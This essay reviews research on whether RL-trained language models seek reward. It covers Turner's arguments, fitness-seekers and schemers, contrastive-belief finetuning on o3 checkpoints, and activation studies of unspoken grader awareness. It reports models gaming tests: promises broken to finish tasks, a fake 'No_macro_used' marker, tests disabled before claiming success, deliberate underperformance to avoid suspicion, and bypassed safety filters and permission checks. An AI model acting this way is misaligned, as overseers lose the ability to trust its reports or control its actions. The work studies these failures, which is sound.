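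Evolution also works less directly than training. It shaped the brain's innate reward circuits, but each brain then learned from its own experience, and evolution didn't correct it during its lifetime. Policy-gradient training repeatedly adjusts the same network that acts. In this respect it is more like an animal's learning during its life, and Byrnes points out that the rewards in that learning are things like food, sex and friendship. People do pursue these, along with many other things.

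### Models that have read about reward

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdraws one step of his earlier argument, that a network could not learn to pursue reward early in training because it would not yet have a concept of reward. That step fits the robot with the button, but not language models, which are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before their reinforcement learning begins. Some of their answers may therefore already involve reasoning about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

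Training can reinforce thoughts about the grader even if they are rare. Suppose a model considers the grader in one answer out of 1,000. A group of 16 answers then has a 1.6% chance of including at least one such answer. Over 10,000 prompts with faulty tests, training could reward the idea in about 160 groups, compared with none if the model had no concept of a grader.

Turner gives two more reasons for taking direct pursuit of reward more seriously than in 2022. Models may have absorbed a stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may behave accordingly. Giving a language model new priorities has also turned out to be easy, so a developer could perhaps get one to put reward first just by telling it to.

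Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser on its own. To prove him wrong, a model would have to interfere with the reward signal, choosing to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings. Its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Turner does not count a model that writes the right test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. This is specification gaming, which many people call "reward hacking", and he argues that a model can find such an unintended solution without caring about the reward.

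The distinction is useful, but a model can game a test without rewriting the scoring program. It might reason carefully about every grader it meets and always produce what that grader rewards. If it never tampered with the reward signal, Turner's prediction would hold, yet the model would be strongly reward-seeking by the definition of Højmark and colleagues, who found that models sided with the grader more often as training went on.

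*Demand characteristics*, a LessWrong essay, explains how such a model could develop without any initial desire for reward. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and change their behaviour to suit it. The essay's hypothetical example is a student who plays a guard in the 1971 Stanford prison experiment. He has read the lead researcher's earlier work and guesses that the study is meant to show guards becoming cruel. When he raises his voice, he hears the researchers react with excitement, so he becomes crueller. Although he has no particular wish to be cruel, he ends up giving the researchers what he thinks they want.

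A language model's training data similarly includes descriptions of how companies evaluate language models. Knowing about a reward signal doesn't make the model want it, just as few people would take up a hobby because someone told them it releases dopamine. But scoring is never perfect, so a model that guesses what the grader is looking for will often score better, and training will strengthen the guessing. This account requires only a belief about the grader and a habit of acting on it.

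It also suggests an experiment in which researchers convince the model that nobody is evaluating it. If cues of being evaluated trigger the habit, the model should then think less about graders. A model that had been pleasing graders to protect some hidden goal would keep pursuing that goal.

### Motives close to reward

Reward is one event in a chain. The model writes a program, the program passes its tests, the grader gives a reward, the algorithm updates the weights, and the company eventually deploys a model with those weights. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a model could aim for any of these events. As long as each event leads to the next, the model will behave in much the same way whichever one it aims for, and training will favour it about equally.

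Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines fitness-seekers as models that aim to have influence once deployed, or aim at a close cause of that influence, such as reward. By analogy with biology, a tendency's "fitness" is how well it survives training. One kind of fitness-seeker seeks reward, and another seeks to be deployed. To tell them apart, developers could truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed-off environment. A reward-seeking model would accept, but a deployment-seeking model would refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

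GRPO illustrates why reward has no special status here. If four answers to a prompt all earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 0. Suppose one answer could sabotage the other three so that they scored 0. Its own reward would still be 1, but its advantage would rise to +1.73, so training would strengthen the sabotage. This case is hypothetical, since answers in a group can't usually affect one another, but it shows that a model that lowered the other answers' rewards could do better in training than one that sought only its own reward.

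Some training methods also give rewards at several points during a task, and strengthen each action according to the rewards that follow it. If a task pays 1 after the first step and 3 after the second, then without discounting the first step gets credit for 4 and the second for 3. Redwood Research suggests that a model might come to care about the credit for its current action rather than the whole task. If the only reward comes at the end, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so training could not distinguish between them.

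Training could produce other kinds of model besides fitness-seekers. A "schemer" pursues deployment as a means to a long-term goal. Redwood Research argues that the extra reasoning this takes might disappear during training, because the model never needs it to score well. A model could also earn full reward through a set of narrow habits, such as passing faulty tests in one kind of task and flattering the user in another. Mallen and Shlegeris think a general motive has an advantage in unfamiliar tasks, where the model has no suitable habit but can work out what will score well. If developers use only a handful of graders, though, a few habits might be enough.

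Nobody knows how much weight to give each of these considerations. Mallen and Shlegeris think the text an AI learns from before reinforcement learning still substantially influences its behaviour, but they expect that influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that this model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives could also change after deployment, for instance if copies of an AI influence one another through shared text.

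A comment on Turner's 2025 essay plausibly describes OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Solving the task in this sense can include tampering with tests. But the commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. If that is right, Turner's reward optimiser may be rare while motives very close to reward are common.

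### What animals want

Neuroscientists use "reward" for food and water, which is partly why it seems obvious that animals seek reward. For a coding model, the closest equivalent of a food pellet is a program that works, and the closest equivalent of dopamine's teaching signal is the advantage. By this comparison, rats and models both pursue things that have brought reward. A hungry rat runs to a pellet without pursuing dopamine, and a model can write a working program without pursuing its advantage.

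The rat also has a signal that rates its plans before any food arrives, which helps it choose between them. Byrnes illustrates this with a fish swimming home through a kelp forest. At a fork, the fish gets the idea of turning right towards the reef where it often feeds, and its brain immediately rates that idea. If it rates better than going home, the idea persists and the fish turns right. Otherwise the fish keeps swimming home, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. A standard policy network has no separate signal that rates its plans.

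Yet the fish's plan is about the reef. The fish uses the rating to choose between plans, but has no plan for raising the rating. Wanting, in Berridge's sense, is also directed at things in the world. The Dead Sea rats wanted the salt lever so much that they nibbled it, and people want food, company and the places where they have enjoyed themselves. This kind of motivating signal explains well why animals pursue things that have brought reward, and why they pursue them harder when hungry.

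The difference explains less about acting on beliefs. The Dead Sea rats had to know that the lever led to salt, and the motivating signal could only increase that knowledge's effect on their behavior. A language model can also know what leads to a high score. Whether it seeks reward then depends on whether training has made it act on that knowledge, which can happen without any equivalent of dopamine.

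The clearest examples of animals pursuing the signal itself are the rats in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, which pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, and people who take drugs that act on the dopamine system. Both had an unusual way to trigger the signal with an ordinary action. The rats pursued the lever, and drug users pursue the drug and are drawn to its cues, without needing to want dopamine as such.

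Electrical stimulation can teach as well as motivate, and teaching alone might have been enough to make the rats stimulate themselves. A policy-gradient network has no dopamine system, but it could learn the same habit if one of its actions happened to raise its own reward. Turner accepts this for a robot that bumps into its reward button while exploring, and recommends keeping the button away until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. Self-stimulation is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between animals and networks than it first appears, although the dopamine system may make the habit more compelling, as theories of addiction suggest.

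Turner also offers some evidence against his own view. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If so, people partly care about an internal state for its own sake. But Berridge's experiments suggest that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, so wanting pleasure is different from wanting the dopamine signal that teaches or motivates. A policy-gradient network may have nothing that corresponds to pleasure.

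### Can training build a motivator?

Natural selection gave animals a brain signal that motivates them to pursue food and mates as they choose what to do, even though no animal ever received its genetic fitness as an input. A process that acts only by changing an agent's design can therefore give the agent a motivator that acts while it is making a choice. Weight updates might do the same for a network. The bandit-playing networks are a simple example, since they learned through policy-gradient training to follow rewards within a game.

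In a language model, the motivator might be a set of activations that estimate how highly a grader would score the answer so far. A low estimate could lead the model to start again, and a high one could lead it to continue. If this improved the model's scores, training would strengthen both the estimate and its influence on what the model wrote. The model could make the estimate from the text so far and what it had learned about graders, so it would not need to receive the reward as an input.

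But the evolutionary precedent also supports Turner. Evolution built a motivator that directs animals towards things that were once correlated with fitness, such as sweet food, rather than towards fitness itself. Training might similarly build a motivator that responds to passing tests or pleasing users. Whether it became a general concern with satisfying graders would depend on the training. A general concern would increase a model's reward more if the model met many kinds of grader, each with different faults, than if it always faced the same tests.

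A motivator of this kind might also differ from dopamine. A drug can raise an animal's dopamine without changing its beliefs about the food in front of it, but the network's motivator could be just a belief about its likely score, combined with a learned tendency to act on that belief. Behavior driven by such a motivator would fit Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking better than most rat behavior does.

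### Reward as evidence

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) rejects an assumption that both sides of the debate tend to share, that an agent that treats reward as important must treat it as a goal. In standard reinforcement learning theory, the agent learns from the same number that defines what it is supposed to achieve. De Font-Reaulx thinks that nothing in people plays both roles. Innate signals from things like food and pain are simple enough to learn from, but if they were also people's goal, love and science would matter only as means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Learned goals, such as the wellbeing of one's children, are more believable, but people must have learned them from something, so they cannot be where learning starts.

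His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the brain tries to estimate and increase. He compares this with vision, in which the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. A reward signal that an agent produces by pressing a button would then be like an optical illusion, which the agent can discount once it knows the cause. He concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not stimulate itself, because it would be deceiving itself about what it was trying to achieve.

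Temporal-difference learning can still work on this account if the signal is right on average. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. With a small learning rate, the estimate will settle close to 1. But if a sweet has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 1, the estimate will approach 1, and eating more sweets will not correct it. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar case, in which healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

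The proposal explains why reading that a doughnut has 600 calories can make it less tempting. It is less successful when knowledge makes no difference, as with the cocaine users who pressed the button for cocaine more even though they judged both buttons worthless. The proposal can allow for such cases, since people can continue to see an optical illusion after someone has explained it. But the more often knowledge makes no difference, the less the brain resembles the rational agent that De Font-Reaulx describes.

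Policy-gradient training does not distinguish between good and misleading evidence of what the user wants. If one program solves the problem and another fools the tests, and both score 1, both get the same advantage. A model might well understand that a test is an imperfect guide to the user's aim, but whenever acting on that understanding lowers its score, training makes it less likely to act that way again. A model that treats reward as evidence of the user's aim is possible in principle, but developers would have to train it so that respecting that aim scored at least as well as exploiting the test.

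### One route among several

A standard policy network has no innate signal that makes rewards attractive while it is acting, so it lacks the route by which a drug or an electrode can directly take over an animal's motivation. Networks could still come to seek reward in other ways, and the missing signal doesn't show that they do so less than animals. Those other ways depend on whether the network has a concept of the grader, whether serving the grader sometimes scores better than doing the task, and whether the network ever does serve the grader.

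Turner's robot, which has no idea that anyone is scoring it, would be unlikely to become a reward-seeker. A language model that has read about graders and is trained on thousands of imperfect tests is much more likely to become one. Neither has a dopamine system, so the lack of one can't explain why the language model is more likely to seek reward.

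## Do trained language models seek reward?

Some models discuss their graders in the reasoning they write before they answer. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found such reasoning in 30 to 32% of transcripts from two checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. But the checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, so they must sometimes have done so without writing about it. A model's reasoning about a grader also often doesn't match what it then does. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed.

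### Changing a belief about the grader

Stating a new belief in the prompt would be the easiest way to change a model's belief, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model that read about a conflict between users and graders sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Such a model may be trying to satisfy a grader even when it appears to ignore one.

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, further training a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. One set might describe how OpenAI's automated graders give higher scores to programs with single quotation marks. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never how AI models respond, so the finetuned model had no example to copy.

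Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show whether it seeks reward, because the model may infer other things from that belief. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts to write them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions. It wrote them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

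The researchers therefore finetuned two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims:

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Comprehensions | Ordinary loops |
| Copy B | Ordinary loops | Comprehensions |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the measure as:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

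If copy A writes comprehensions 80% of the time and copy B 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

In other versions, the grader's opponent was OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation, which the researchers expected to matter least to a model. They also tested the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between programs that handle errors gracefully and programs that stop at once. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little other reason to switch. The researchers averaged results across these choices in log-odds because percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%. For example, going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them.

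### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. They told the model whom to serve, kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction from its reasoning and trained it on the result. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three aims. The version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap when the grader and users disagreed.

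The method worked less well on the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of coding tasks. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that training moved it towards users but not far enough. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the gap in a single version hard to interpret. Comparing two versions of the same model is more reliable, because any accidental bias in the documents should affect both.

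The two models that learned to edit test files during Redwood Research's training allowed this kind of comparison. The table gives the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions, in percentage points:

| Model | Before Redwood's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood also had the impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi, and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more explicitly about reward. Part of the difference might come from the documents, which were about OpenAI and may have been less relevant to Kimi, a Chinese model. In one set of tasks, Kimi's gaps after training were smaller or negative, though with wide margins of error.

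A model that edited test files only out of fixed habit would not need any belief about a grader, and the habit would give it no reason to replace its loops with comprehensions. The larger gaps are therefore evidence that Redwood's training both strengthened behavior that had scored well and made the models more likely to choose what they believed a grader would reward.

### Code and promises in an o3 training run

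The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run that developed o3's capabilities. The run included no safety training, and these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. From each checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 models, covering every pairing of the four authorities, all three coding choices and both directions. They compared the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

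Late checkpoints sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the European regulation more than early ones did. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clearest on short Python problems and tasks that involved keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and tasks with an ethical dilemma.

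Højmark and colleagues separately examined several possible explanations for the change, including longer reasoning and whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The pairs without the grader can't rule out better absorption on their own, because a model with no preference between users and executives would show no gap however well it had learned what each wanted.

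The researchers then replaced the choice of coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it could not complete the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded task completion at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

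| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed most when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise more reliably than the early checkpoint did, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. A developer who tested the models only under this condition would have concluded that training had made them more honest.

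The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour only a little at the early checkpoint but heavily at the late one.

In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that it could not finish. It concluded that the tests would fail, promised never to use the tool, and then used it. This is a clear case of a model choosing what it expected a grader to reward, even though it had noted that its developer wanted something else.

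### How far the results go

All the evidence that reward-seeking grew during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models. OpenAI's safety training might have reduced reward-seeking before release, but the released model gpt-oss-120b still favoured the grader by 33 points before Redwood trained it further.

The method also works only if finetuning changes the intended belief and little else. The documents never showed models behaving in any particular way, but the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after finetuning on unrelated tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks, so a small gap might reflect weak recall rather than indifference to the grader. Most of the tasks were short, unlike the long research projects where reward-seeking could do the most damage.

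The experiments also do not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Both motives lead to the same choice while the grader has power over the model. If the grader lost that power, a model that valued approval only as a means would have no further reason to please it, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this case. Their results are not evidence that models pursue the reward signal itself.

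### Awareness that models keep to themselves

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders inside its models' activations. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two examples of what the company then called a rare phenomenon. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and added a line setting an otherwise useless variable, "No_macro_used", to "True". The model wrote nothing about being graded, but a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases about signalling to checkers and cheating detection. Anthropic did not test whether the activations behind these phrases had caused the behaviour.

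Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test for unspoken awareness of a grader. Researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of many coding transcripts, translated the activations at those points into words, and had a Claude model judge whether the results showed such awareness. They called the awareness "nominal" if the model only registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it considered how to satisfy one.

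The translating tool's output sometimes includes made-up details, so the researchers checked it with a simpler method. They recorded activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and for versions which added that the code would be graded. They then looked for the difference between these activations in the transcripts, and it was stronger in those where the translating tool had detected grader awareness. A third method, sparse autoencoders, did not detect grader awareness, which Anthropic attributes to limits of that method.

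Unspoken grader awareness was common in coding environments where Anthropic saw a high risk that a model would exploit an AI grader, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Awareness became more common in these environments over the training run, especially the nominal kind. A monitor that could read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that around 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, showed signs of unspoken grader awareness.

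Nominal awareness is not reward-seeking in any of the senses used here, since a student can know that an exam has an examiner without trying to please her. To test whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened the corresponding pattern in the model's activations while it worked on high-risk coding tasks. This made the model less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its virtues or say that it was following instructions. Its scores for behaviour also fell. The researchers did not measure other effects, but the programs seemed to change little, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

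This is evidence that the model's awareness of a grader caused some of the behavior that earned it reward, but the effects were mostly superficial. Awareness of a grader might also trigger fixed habits, such as always adding a reassuring sentence. To show that the model was choosing what it believed the grader wanted, the researchers would need to change that belief and see the model adapt, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Anthropic also did not strengthen the pattern to see whether the model would cheat more. It ran these tests on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

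Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to such motives. The review of training data in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers awareness of graders that the model expresses in words. But the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Cheating on a test and changing the score

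Alex Turner now accepts that a language model may know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, but he still thinks people misread much of this evidence. People use "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and optimising reward for its own sake, so examples of specification gaming can look like evidence that a model is optimising reward for its own sake. Optimising reward would mean, for instance, rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns the highest number, or searching for whatever strange input the reward model scores highest.

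Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, as evidence that models showed little tendency to seek the reward signal itself. The researchers gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This was reasonable evidence about a model of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning.

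Turner also acknowledges that a model could optimise reward without tampering, by choosing each action because it will score well. He doubts that anyone can test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might mean only that it wants to do the job well, might be imitating what it has read about AIs, or might want reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' method helps test some of these explanations. If the late o3 checkpoint had cared only about doing a good job by its developer's standards, learning that the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership should not have led it to break its promise.

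Turner predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser. A model would disprove this if it interfered with its reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time. Disproving Turner's further prediction about the cause would also require evidence that the model was not just acting out stories about reward-hungry AIs, such as the same result from a model that had never read about AI.

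The 87% figure doesn't meet this standard, although it is above 70%. The o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, and it did not interfere with the scoring process. Some other cases come closer to meeting it, because Turner counts deceiving whatever assigns the reward as interfering with it. The false "No_macro_used" marker looks like an attempt at such deception. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. These cases suggest that models sometimes try to manipulate a grader's judgement. But they are single episodes, and in the macro case the model was still trying to do the task, so neither shows a general preference for reward over the task.

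### Do models seek reward only when they expect a grade?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. But some regular users say they have never seen it cheat. They argue that if it treated every request as a test with a hidden answer key, it would waste so much effort looking for the key that it would be nearly useless.

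These sceptics accept that models adapt to their beliefs about graders in some settings. They suggest that reinforcement learning has taught models to do this when a task looks like an exam, with a clear goal, an automatic score and nobody to talk to. A conversation with a programmer about how to design an app doesn't look like an exam, and the model behaves differently there. People likewise study the marking scheme for an exam but don't look for one at work.

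The sceptics add that the faults people notice in everyday use are mostly fixed habits. If a user tells Claude Fable 5 that its reassuring phrases are annoying, it will agree, explain why, and keep using them. A model that was flexibly trying to please the user, or a grader standing in for the user, would stop. If the sceptics are right, everyday faults mostly come from models repeating what has scored well, even though the experiments show models acting on beliefs about a grader.

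Anthropic's findings give this view some support. The company found little grader awareness in transcripts of everyday internal use of its model. For Fable 5.1, it reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from internal use, it caught the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks turned off, to complete users' tasks. Yet Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The most worrying behaviour did occur in tests, though the monitoring of internal use may not have been looking for ordinary cheating in programming.

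Other heavy users do report cheating in everyday work, especially when they leave a model alone for hours with a difficult task. For example, a model told to work until hundreds of tests pass may disable the ones it can't satisfy and then claim success. How long a model works without supervision might therefore matter more than whether the task looks like an exam. These factors are hard to separate, because long unsupervised jobs often come with automatic tests. Even if the problem were confined to exam-like settings, it would still affect a lot of real work as more people give agents a goal and a score and leave them unsupervised.

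The lack of cheating in conversation is also weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems. A discussion about software design has no answer key to steal, and a person reading every reply may catch a trick. Developers train models on open-ended work using AI graders with long lists of criteria. When a model can't easily guess or fool such a grader, the best way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeking model would then be helpful in conversation but cheat on a badly designed test.

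Anthropic came closest to testing whether the setting matters. Its researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, with more natural requests and parts of the software in which people use Claude. The model then did less of the hedging and self-praise that its graders seemed to reward, and its scores fell. Its awareness of graders fell only modestly, so something else about the setting must also have affected its behaviour. Researchers could find out whether a model's ordinary helpfulness depends on what it believes about graders by using opposing documents, as in the o3 experiments, and then testing the model in conversation. Højmark and colleagues used this method only on coding tasks and tests of honesty.
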